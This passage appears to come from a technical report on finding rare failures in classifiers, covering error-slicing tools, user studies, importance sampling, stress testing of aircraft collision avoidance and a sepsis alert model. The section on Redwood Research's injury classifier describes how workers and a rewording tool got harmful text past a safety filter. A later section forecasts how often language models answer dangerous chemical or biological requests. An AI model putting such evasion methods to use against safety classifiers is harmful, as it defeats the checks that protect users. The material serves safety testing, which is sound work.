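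- a shortage of side-view images in a detector of enlarged hearts
- wrong labels on 30% of the positive front-view images in a general detector of abnormalities

They trained and tested each classifier 100 times on different samples. The table gives the average precision at 10 for some of the combinations they tried.

| Information used for grouping | Shortcut | Rare view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
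| Image only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Metadata only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| No grouping: share of all errors in the weak subgroup | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The score of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks because the metadata include each X-ray's view, and a hospital with this information could simply compare error rates by view. On wrong labels, only three of the seven combinations tested did better than no grouping. Even that comparison favours the software, because the researchers reported the best of up to five groups in each run.

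The method also lists words that are more common in the reports and metadata of misclassified images than in those of correctly classified ones. For the shortcut, these included "tube" and "line", which clearly point to medical devices. For the wrong labels, the word was "portable", which is a useful clue only to someone who knows that portable X-rays are normally taken from the front.

A description can match a group of images well without explaining why the model failed on them. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *CB-SLICE* by using concept bottleneck models. These models first predict concepts that people can understand, such as "asymmetry" in a skin lesion, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE changes one concept at a time to find which affect the output most, then clusters the errors by the model's predictions for those concepts.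 It describes each cluster using the concepts that most affect whether a case belongs to that cluster.

Konforti and colleagues compared the method with Domino and others on four sets of images with known failures, such as land birds photographed over water. They measured precision at 10 and the share of the whole matched group that belonged to the known failure. The results below are for concept bottleneck models whose two parts were trained together.

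| Images | Domino: top ten | Domino: whole group | CB-SLICE: top ten | CB-SLICE: whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water birds | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Pairs of digits | 0.41 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The Domino columns show that a group's ten most typical images can misrepresent the whole group. For cats and dogs, nearly nine of those ten images belonged to the known failure, but only 40% of the group did. CB-SLICE does better partly because it clusters only errors, while Domino's groups can also contain correctly classified images.

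CB-SLICE also had the advantage that the list of concepts included the feature behind the shortcut in all four datasets. If a skin cancer model's concepts did not include "ink mark", the method could not identify ink marks as the problem. CB-SLICE did find a failure that the researchers had not planted, in which the model misread some handwritten threes as twos. But it works only on concept bottleneck models, so a hospital could not apply it directly to an ordinary classifier.

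### Language models as error inspectors

A language model can propose possible failures without seeing any errors, because it can draw on what people have written about things that are hard to recognise. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this to study object detectors, which find and label the objects in an image. The method gives a language model a short description of the task and asks for conditions that might cause failures, such as "bicycle at night". The method also adds hypotheses based on descriptions of objects in the actual images.

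A model that handles both images and text then assesses whether each hypothesis applies to each object. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how strongly the model's output favors "yes" over "no". If the hypothesis describes a real failure, the detector should make more errors as the score rises. The method keeps only objects with scores above 0.5, sorts them by score, and fits a straight line to the errors in each stretch of the list. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. At that slope, the error rate would rise by 10 percentage points between scores of 0.5 and 1.

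Choosing the steepest of many slopes makes a chance pattern more likely to pass the test, which is another form of the multiple testing problem. A test that instead required a strong and statistically significant correlation did about as well, even with a correction for multiple testing. The slope test was only slightly better than a simple error-rate threshold, raising a combined measure of precision and recall by 3.7% on average.

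To evaluate the method, three computer vision researchers studied the errors of several detectors on more than 12,000 images and defined 21 types of detection failure. Annotators spent 1,500 hours labelling examples of these and of a similar set of image segmentation failures. On detection failures, GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method. Hypotheses based only on the task description scored 0.62, while those based on the images scored 0.21. GH-ESD's performance therefore seems to come mostly from general knowledge of what makes objects hard to see. This is encouraging for detecting bicycles and pedestrians, but a language model may know much less about what causes errors in a new medical device.

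Zhang and colleagues made the evaluation easier than real inspection by replacing every detector output outside the defined failures with the correct answer, so the software never had to separate a pattern from the scattered errors that real detectors make. They report that 74% of the method's 102 hypotheses were relevant to a known failure and that together the hypotheses covered 90% of the known failures. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that had proposed hypotheses, also judged their relevance. This evidence doesn't show that the method can replace a human inspector, though it looks like an easy way to find things to check.

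### Fifteen students and 180 hypotheses

All these scores measure whether software forms the right groups, not whether a person who looks at a group will draw the right conclusion from it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested the latter in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 computer science students who had some machine learning experience.

The researchers trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and collected its errors on aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They did not plant any failures. Domino and PlaneSpot, a similar algorithm that uses the network's own internal features and confidence, each produced 20 groups of images. As a baseline, the researchers also made 20 groups of randomly chosen errors.

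Each student saw 12 groups, four from each source, without knowing which algorithm had produced them. For each group, the student saw 20 images with the errors marked, wrote one hypothesis about where the detector seemed to fail, and selected the images that matched it. Three students saw each group, and the study produced 180 hypotheses in total.

To test a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to find other images that might match it, checked them by hand and kept up to 40. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the hypotheses. They called a hypothesis correct if the detector's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower on these images than on a comparison sample of the same kind of object.

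| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images that matched the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Overall, 70 of the 136 hypotheses were correct. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Students also found the groups from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors.

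PlaneSpot's groups were as easy to describe as Domino's, and as many of their images matched the descriptions, but fewer of the resulting hypotheses were correct. Overall, the number of matching images was almost uncorrelated with whether a hypothesis was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two algorithms.

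Johnson and colleagues convincingly explain this by noting that the algorithms favour images with errors, so they can gather the few failures from a group on which the detector usually succeeds. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the giraffes that stand near zebras. It misses the giraffe in 20 out of 200 such photographs. If an algorithm groups those 20 photographs, "giraffes near zebras" will look like an obvious failure mode, and every image will match the description. The inspector can discover the mistake only by looking at the other 180 photographs.

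The students often disagreed as well. All three viewers gave the same description, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the groups from the two algorithms, and three different descriptions for 30%. Johnson and colleagues suggest that disagreement could be useful, because a team could discuss several explanations and test each one. This seems sensible, but the disagreement also means that one person auditing alone will probably miss some explanations that another would propose.

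The percentages depend on how the researchers defined a correct hypothesis. The detector found 88% of the broccoli in the comparison sample but 58% in all the broccoli photographs. If it had found 60% of the broccoli in the images matching a description, that description would have counted as a failure, even though the detector did slightly better on those images than on broccoli in general. The researchers chose this comparison because CLIP tends to retrieve clear views of an object, which could make both samples easier than average. When they compared the matching images with the whole class, fewer hypotheses counted as correct, but the main findings held.

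The random baseline also poorly represents careful manual inspection. Students had to describe 20 unrelated errors with a single phrase, whereas an inspector who follows Ng's method sorts errors into several categories and can also look at correct answers. The 35% therefore reflects people having to give one explanation for a random sample, and is not an estimate of how often a radiologist with time to investigate would be right.

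### Explanations and unknown shortcuts

Inspectors also use explanation methods, such as the saliency maps in the hip-fracture audit, to see what a model relies on. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether these methods reveal a shortcut that the inspector doesn't already suspect.

The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a shortcut in some of the training sets. In one set, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. The other shortcuts were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned a shortcut, they added the feature to images that the network had placed in other classes and counted how many switched to the associated class. If more than 85% switched,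 they treated the network as dependent on the shortcut. They treated a network as normal if less than 10% switched for every shortcut.

The study covered three kinds of explanation: saliency maps, scores for concepts chosen by the user, and lists of the most influential training examples. The maps and concept scores could detect the shortcut when the researchers knew what it was and it was easy to see. They worked less well when the shortcut was the blurred background. The researchers could not reliably tell networks that relied on the shortcut from normal ones by comparing explanations for images without it. The maps also sometimes falsely indicated that a network used the shortcut.

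Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants saw explanations and others saw only the model's predictions. None of the explanation methods helped participants who had not been told about possible shortcuts. For those who had been told, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible shortcuts.

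*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation detect unknown shortcuts, and concludes, more optimistically, that some may be effective. But a measurable difference between explanations helps an inspector only if they can notice it and understand what it means.

People can notice a fault in an explanation when they see the right examples. *Effect of Errors on the Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Bracamonte, Hidano and Kiyomoto, 2022) describes an experiment in which 289 online workers were shown a program that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 89% accuracy. Each worker saw four reviews with the most influential words highlighted. In some groups, the program always treated "recommend" as a sign of a negative review, while in others the faults followed no pattern.

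Workers who saw the pattern were less willing to recommend the program, and more of them cited the highlighted words as their reason. But the pattern explained only about 3% of the variation in their answers, compared with 22% for whether the four predictions were right or wrong. In a second experiment, 277 workers chose between this program and one with 87% accuracy, and fewer chose the more accurate program when its explanations showed the pattern. The researchers had picked the examples by hand, so the workers did not have to find the fault among thousands of ordinary reviews.

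### Checklists and crowds

People can write new test cases from a list of things to try, instead of sorting existing errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which lists abilities a language system should have, such as handling negation, and provides templates that generate many similar sentences. In an experiment with 18 practitioners, those who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not.

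*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, in which a language model suggests new tests similar to those that have already exposed failures. A person decides which tests are valid and worth pursuing, and still has to judge what the correct answers are. Ribeiro and Lundberg report that AdaTest made experts and non-experts five to ten times more effective at finding bugs than existing approaches did.

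In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015) paid online workers for finding web pages that a classifier got wrong, with larger payments when the classifier was more confident in its mistake. The workers found more errors than conventional sampling did, especially confident ones, and many of the errors formed coherent groups that the model had missed entirely. Paying by confidence is a clever incentive for safety work, because a classifier that can abstain will not refer its confident errors to a person.

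These studies count the failures that people found but don't measure whether people explained them correctly. They also rely on tasks where new cases are easy to obtain, since anyone can write a sentence with a negation or search for a web page. An inspector can't create a new X-ray of a patient with Paget's disease that easily.

### From students to hospitals and cars

Most participants in these experiments probably had no special knowledge of the images or texts they judged. This probably mattered little for photographs of giraffes and broccoli, which almost anyone can interpret, but a student looking at missed hip fractures would be unlikely to recognise diseased bone. Johnson and colleagues expect that clinicians may interpret groups differently and describe them better. Attaoui and colleagues regard their students' 89% success rate as a minimum for experienced engineers. Both expectations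 are plausible, but neither study tested them. Experts also have habits, and a radiologist may be quick to attribute a classifier's error to whatever makes an image difficult for humans.

Having too few errors to group is a more serious obstacle. Johnson and colleagues' detector missed between 17% and 42% of the objects in the five classes, which gave the algorithms plenty of errors to group. The hip-fracture audit had only ten errors, too few to fill even one of the groups of 20 that the students saw. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit found that grouping worked better on wrong labels when the weak subgroup made up 30% of the test set instead of 20%. When a classifier is nearly ready for release, a dangerous subgroup may make up less than 1% of the test set.

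The experiments also tend to leave out rare subgroups. Johnson and colleagues excluded 44 of the 180 hypotheses, for which they could not find 15 matching images. Judging from the published standard errors, about 50 of the 60 hypotheses based on random errors remained, but only 40 to 45 of the 60 for each algorithm. The success rates are therefore least informative about narrow descriptions, which may include the failures most likely to go unnoticed in an ordinary test set.

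A convincing group of errors can still lead to a false conclusion. This finding seems the most likely to carry over to other images and other users, because it follows from how the algorithms select images. Hypotheses from slice discovery therefore need the same check on new cases as those from manual inspection. Sometimes the existing data contain too few cases for this check. Zhang and colleagues could not confirm or reject the hypothesis that detectors fail on cars hidden behind trees, because their images included too few such cars.

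## Deliberate search for failures with chosen, generated and simulated inputs

When a test set has too few cases of some kind, such as cars hidden behind trees, developers can seek out more, generate them with software, or build the scene in a simulator. This is targeted search, which means choosing inputs to make a system fail. It can find a rare failure with far fewer tests than random sampling needs, but the number of failures it finds is a poor guide to how often the system will fail in use.

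A hypothetical pedestrian detector never misses a pedestrian in clear view, but it misses 2% in fog and 30% of those who stand in front of a low sun. A tester who suspects that poor visibility causes misses runs 1,000 tests, mostly in fog and low sun.

| Condition | Share of real encounters | Miss rate | Tests | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 98.9% | 0% | 200 | 0 |
| Fog | 1% | 2% | 400 | 8 |
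| Low sun | 0.1% | 30% | 400 | 120 |

In real traffic, the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 2,000. A thousand random tests would have a 61% chance of producing no misses, while the search produces 128 in the same number of tests. That is a miss rate of 12.8%, or 256 times the rate in real traffic. If the tester had spent every test on low sun, the same detector would have had a miss rate of 30%. The count depends on where the tester looks, and it can also fall after a repair merely because the second search was less thorough.

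### Recovering the true rate

Importance sampling corrects for the tester's choices. Let P(x) be the probability of meeting input x in use, and f(x) the chance that the system fails on it. The true failure rate p is the sum of P(x) × f(x) over all inputs. If the tester draws inputs from a different distribution, Q, multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σₓ P(x) × f(x) = Σₓ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × f(x)

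The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from Q, with each failure weighted by P(x)/Q(x). After n tests, the estimate is therefore the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by n.

In the example, fog makes up 1% of real encounters but 40% of the tests, so each miss in fog has a weight of 0.01/0.4, or 0.025. Each miss in low sun has a weight of 0.0025. The estimate is (8 × 0.025 + 120 × 0.0025)/1,000, which is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. Getting the standard error down to a tenth of the true rate would take about 2,200 tests of this kind, compared with 200,000 random ones.

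The method goes wrong when the search neglects a region where the system fails. Suppose the tester still runs 40% of the tests in fog but hasn't thought of low sun, which comes up only once in 10,000 tests. A run of 1,000 tests then has a 97% chance of including no miss in low sun. If it includes none, the estimate will be about 0.0002, less than half the true rate, and nothing in the results will reveal the problem. In the other 3% of cases, a single miss with a weight of 10 will push the estimate to about 0.01, which is 20 times too high. The average over many repetitions is still correct, but a tester who runs the procedure once will probably conclude that the detector is safer than it is. If the search can never produce low sun, even the average is wrong, and running more tests won't correct it.

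The weights also require someone to know P(x), meaning how often fog and low sun occur where the car will drive.

### A learned failure predictor

In the fog example, a person had to suspect that fog might cause failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) instead trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. A nearly finished system rarely fails, so it provides almost no failures for the network to learn from. The researchers therefore trained the network on records from earlier versions of the same system, which had failed often during training.

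The tests used two simulated control systems that had learned by trial and error. One drove a car around a track and failed if the car hit a wall. The other kept a humanoid body standing and failed if the body fell over. To find a failure, the search drew many starting conditions at random, ran the system on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the system failed. To estimate the failure rate, the method used importance sampling.

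| Task | Random testing | Learned search |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure: driving | 1,000 runs | 5 runs |
| Find one failure: humanoid | 110,000 runs | 33 runs |
| Estimate the failure rate: driving | 11,000 runs | 750 runs |
| Estimate the failure rate: humanoid | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs |

The first two rows are medians over five trained systems. An estimate counted as good enough if it came within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. For the humanoid, random testing took about 77 hours to find a failure, while the search took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training the predictor.

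The reduction in testing is much larger for finding a failure (about 3,100 times for the humanoid) than for estimating the rate (34 times), because a search can find a failure by exploiting one weak spot, while an estimate has to cover all of them. Uesato and colleagues prove that drawing inputs in proportion to P(x) × √f(x) gives the most precise estimate. For the pedestrian detector, the inputs would be 72% fog, 28% low sun and no clear views, which would reduce the 2,200 tests to about 1,440. Skipping clear views is safe only if the detector never fails in them, and a learned predictor can be wrong about that.

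The predictor also cannot help find a failure that earlier versions did not share. As a partial safeguard, the researchers suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at most doubles the amount of testing. They confirmed their estimates with 5 million random driving runs and 20 million humanoid runs. That check would be infeasible for a system that fails once in a billion runs, so its developers would have to trust the predictor's coverage without verifying it.

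Random testing was also a poor way to choose between systems. Of 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training, 36 never failed under random testing, which left no basis for choosing among those 36. The version selected using the learned search was more than three times as reliable as the one selected using random testing.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Importance sampling works poorly for inputs with many dimensions, such as images with thousands of pixels. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) instead use multi-level splitting, which needs a score for how close an input comes to causing a failure. For a classifier, this can be the highest score among the wrong categories minus the score of the right one, so zero or more means an error.

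The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and score them.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the new level.
3. Copy these inputs until there are 10,000 again, then alter each copy at random many times, rejecting any change that takes it below the level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches zero.

The probability of a failure is the product of the shares that passed each level:

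P(failure) = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_K

If six rounds each keep a tenth of the inputs and 30% of the last set are failures, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million, even though no round requires estimating a proportion smaller than one in ten.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The network was small enough for formal verification, which proves mathematically whether any input can break a rule. Verification had shown that 172 of 500 rules could be broken. Random sampling with 10 billion inputs per rule found no violation for 8 of the 172. Splitting found violations for all 172, typically in 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes, and reported none for the other 328 rules.

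The procedure stops once its estimate falls below a preset limit, so a report of no violations doesn't prove that none exist. The probabilities also refer to inputs that the researchers drew evenly from a chosen range. A violation that takes up a billionth of that range might be common on real roads, or might never happen.

### Near collisions between aircraft

An airborne collision avoidance system tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searched for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace an older system, TCAS. It looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

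Almost any such system can fail if pilots behave absurdly enough. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. It gives each simulated encounter a total reward made up of two parts:

- a fixed bonus if a near collision occurs, or a penalty equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft if it does not
- the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of the events along the way

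The distance penalty guides the search towards closer passes before it has found any failure. The reward also adds the logarithms of the manoeuvres' probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so unlikely manoeuvres lower the reward. The search builds a tree of possible events, returning often to promising branches but still trying neglected ones. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator is too complicated for the search to control the aircraft directly, so the search chooses the seeds of the simulator's random number generators.

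Lee and colleagues searched for failures and found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. Because the search was looking for failures, these proportions don't measure the risk of collision. In ordinary simulation of about 6 million two-aircraft encounters, a later prototype had near collisions in 1.7 of every 10,000, roughly 1,000 times lower than the 18% found by the search.

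Given the same computing time and 100 starting positions, random simulation found no near collisions. This comparison probably overstates the search's advantage somewhat. If testers drew new starting positions each time, the rate of 1.7 in 10,000 suggests that random simulation would produce a near collision about every 5,700 encounters, although it still wouldn't search for the most likely route to one.

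The most useful discovery was that, because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs, three aircraft could in rare cases all receive conflicting messages. The system then instructed all three to fly at the same vertical rate, so they drew together without gaining separation. The development team already knew of the problem and was working on it. Many other failures required a pilot to turn or climb very aggressively at the worst moment.

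The credibility of these findings depends on the simulator. It modelled sensors as perfect and pilots as always obeying after a fixed delay, so it could not reveal failures caused by sensor noise or disobedience. It also left out the early warnings that make real pilots aware of nearby traffic, so it probably made some of the reckless manoeuvres look more likely than they are. When a search found nothing, the researchers could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one. Their results still contributed to the case for certifying ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018.

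### Confused categories

Image classifiers rarely come with a simulator or a model of how likely each image is. A less demanding search uses the network's internal activity to decide which categories to inspect. *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (Tian, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepInspect, a tool that does this without labels or generated images.

DeepInspect groups images by the category the classifier assigned to them. For each category, it records how often each of the network's units is active, which gives a list of probabilities. If the lists for two categories are unusually close together, the network probably doesn't distinguish them well. The distance between categories a and b is

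Δ(a, b) = √( Σᵢ [P(unit i active | a) − P(unit i active | b)]² )

The same distances can suggest bias. If "baby" is much closer to "woman" than to "man", the classifier may label a man holding a baby as a woman. DeepInspect measures this bias as the difference between the two distances, divided by their sum.

Tian and colleagues checked DeepInspect by using labelled test images to find which pairs of categories each classifier confused. They counted a pair as confused if its error rate was more than one standard deviation above the average for all pairs. On a collection of everyday photographs with 80 categories, 178 of the 3,160 pairs met this threshold. DeepInspect flagged 394 pairs, including 138 of the 178, while a random choice of 394 pairs included only 22. The 31 pairs that DeepInspect flagged most strongly were all correct. On average, about two-thirds of its bias reports were correct.

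The tool did much worse on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. It flagged about 74,000 pairs, but the classifier actually confused only 5% of them. That is still four times better than chance, but no inspector would work through such a list. Like Ng's tally of causes, the tool's ranking does not factor in harm.

### The injury classifier

Both people and software can search for failures, and developers can then retrain the classifier on what they find, which is called adversarial training. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a project at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was an early attempt to make this work for rare, severe failures. A language model wrote the next sentence of a story, and a classifier had to block any sentence in which a character got hurt. An injury that the classifier missed stood in for a catastrophe,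 although the stories were harmless.

The researchers trained a first version of the classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, then ran three rounds of search. In the first round, hired workers wrote excerpts that described an injury but got a low score from the classifier. In the second, a language model paraphrased those excerpts. In the third, workers used a software tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples. Each time, the researchers removed an equal number of ordinary examples so that a larger training set could not explain any improvement.

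| Measure | Before the three rounds | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the aid | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without the aid | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in an ordinary test set | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless excerpts blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Failures became about twice as hard to find, but someone using the software aid still needed less than half an hour to find one. The error rate on ordinary inputs didn't change measurably, but this is weak evidence either way. Halving the miss rate would have been expected to reduce the number of missed injuries from two to one, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

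The miss rate was low mainly because the classifier blocked anything that scored above about 0.2%. This threshold also rejected a quarter of harmless excerpts, which mattered little because the language model could simply write another sentence. A hospital cannot replace a healthy patient who gets a false alarm, so it could not lower its threshold nearly as far.

In September 2022, the project's lead author, writing as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, said that the work had fallen well short of its aim of a classifier that never failed, and that the team's first announcement had been too positive. A team member had since searched for about 40 minutes and found a blatant injury that the final classifier let through. The workers had mostly produced borderline cases, because their instructions rewarded low scores rather than obvious injuries.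 Retraining on these cases gave the classifier few examples of the worst ones.

### Whether repairs generalise

Retraining on a found failure may correct the weakness behind it, but it may also teach the classifier only those particular cases or create errors elsewhere. Even a small increase in errors elsewhere can cancel the gain in accuracy. Model A from the earlier example was wrong on 50% of a subgroup that made up 1% of cases, and on 1% of the rest. If retraining lowered the subgroup's error rate to 5% but raised the rate elsewhere to 1.5%, the overall error rate would rise slightly, from 1.49% to about 1.54%.

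With the severities in that example, expected harm still falls by 87%, so the repair is worth making. But this assumes the new errors are mild. If they affect another high-severity subgroup, the repair has moved the danger from one group of patients to another. Developers would also have trouble noticing, because they would need about 7,700 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% with separate random samples.

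The injury classifier provides some evidence that repairs generalise. After it was trained only on the handwritten and paraphrased examples, people using the software aid took longer to defeat it, even though the aid had produced none of those examples. Inputs found to defeat the final version also defeated the earlier versions nearly as often. Ziegler and colleagues reasonably infer that most of the remaining weaknesses predated the retraining.

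The classifier may instead have learned to recognise the style of the workers' examples, which dmz suspects accounts for much of the measured gain. A classifier that flags odd phrasing would resist similar attacks without being any better at recognising injuries, and would still miss injuries described in ordinary prose. The unchanged miss rate on ordinary excerpts fits this explanation, although the test was too small to confirm it.

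Other experiments show more clearly that a repair can fix known failures without preventing others. Uesato and colleagues reran their simulated systems on the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. One of the five humanoid systems now handled them all but still fell from other starting positions.

Webb and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits to withstand changes in pixel brightness of up to a tenth of the full range, and measured its resistance to larger changes as training went on. Its resistance to changes twice that size improved, but for changes three times that size it began to decline after about 20 of the 100 passes through the training data.

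Training against small disturbances also did not eliminate ordinary confusions. Tian and colleagues examined three image classifiers that other researchers had trained this way. All three still tended to mix up cats with dogs, birds with deer, and cars with trucks. Tian and colleagues suggest that these confusions come from the training data, which the classifiers shared.

These results suggest that a repair often helps with similar failures, but that its effect on other cases is hard to predict. None of the experiments repaired failures in a recognisable subgroup, such as hips with diseased bone, and then measured performance on every other subgroup, so they don't show how often a repair harms other patients.

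Developers can search for such harm directly. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, in parallel simulations and rewarded the search for finding encounters in which only one system failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. ACAS X is safer overall, with 17% to 54% fewer near collisions in large simulations. One reason it fails in some encounters that TCAS handles is that it issues alerts later, to avoid unnecessary ones, which leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Developers could compare a classifier before and after retraining in the same way, by looking for inputs that only the new version gets wrong.

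### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Some failures are too rare to appear in testing but will almost certainly appear in use, because a language model can receive billions of queries a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict these failures from a small test set. A language model can give different answers to the same query, so a query that gets a safe answer in one test may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful one. Their method uses this chance, called the query's "elicitation probability", because it provides more information than a single pass or fail.

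The forecast uses only the riskiest queries. Let Q(n) be the probability that just one query in n reaches or exceeds. (This Q is unrelated to the sampling distribution above.) For many kinds of data, statistical theory predicts a regular pattern in such extremes. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

log(−log Q(n)) = c − k × log n

where c and k are constants. They estimate these from the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extend the line to larger values of n.

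In an invented example, the riskiest 1% of queries have at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. These chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third when the queries are ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the exponent will be about −2.7 for one query in 10,000 and −1.8 for one in 100,000. The forecast is that one query in 100,000 will have at least a 1.7% chance of a harmful answer, although no query in a test of 1,000 came close to that.

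Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% did, and the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten). If both figures cover the same forecasts, the ones outside the factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the queries.

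These forecasts are useful for deciding where to search more closely, but they are too imprecise to support a claim that a system meets a strict safety target. Ten queries determine the whole line, so a different test set can give a different forecast. The method also assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, so it doesn't account for people who adapt their requests after seeing what works.

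*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies a related calculation. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ, and queries arrive independently, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 99.99% of queries are below the threshold, 10,000 queries have a 63% chance of including at least one above it. The experiment used 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, and put 30% of the resulting 7,725 in the test set and 70% in the set representing later use. The second set was therefore only about 2.3 times as large as the first, whereas going from 900 queries to 90,000 is a hundredfold increase. If paraphrases of the same query ended up in both sets, the forecast was even easier, because the test set contained queries very similar to those in the later set.

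## Failures that appeared after deployment

Some failures appear only once a system is in use. Researchers can measure error rates by testing a released product on a hospital's own patients, but this often doesn't reveal the cause. Accident investigators reconstruct a single event in detail, but they can't determine from it how often similar failures happen.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

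Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites an increase in deaths of about 4% for each hour that treatment is delayed. Epic, a maker of patient-record software, offers hospitals a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

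The model's AUC was 0.63, which Wong and colleagues call substantially worse than the performance Epic had reported. A later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, reports that the model's sensitivity in that study was 33% and that 12% of its alerts were correct. These percentages imply roughly the following counts per 1,000 stays.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
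|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 169 | 192 |
| No alert | 47 | 761 | 808 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases while raising an alert for almost one patient in five. The chance of sepsis was only 12% for patients with an alert, compared with 7% for all patients and about 6% for those without an alert. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. Another review, *Transforming sepsis management*, reports about 109 alerts per true case, presumably because it counts repeated alerts for the same patient.

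*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Healthcare IT News) quotes Epic's reply that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. Raising the threshold would reduce the alerts, but the model would miss more of the 70 cases than the 47 it already missed.

Epic developed and validated its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, so the labels are a more likely explanation for its failures than a shortage of data. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. His team and Epic also disagreed about when sepsis begins.

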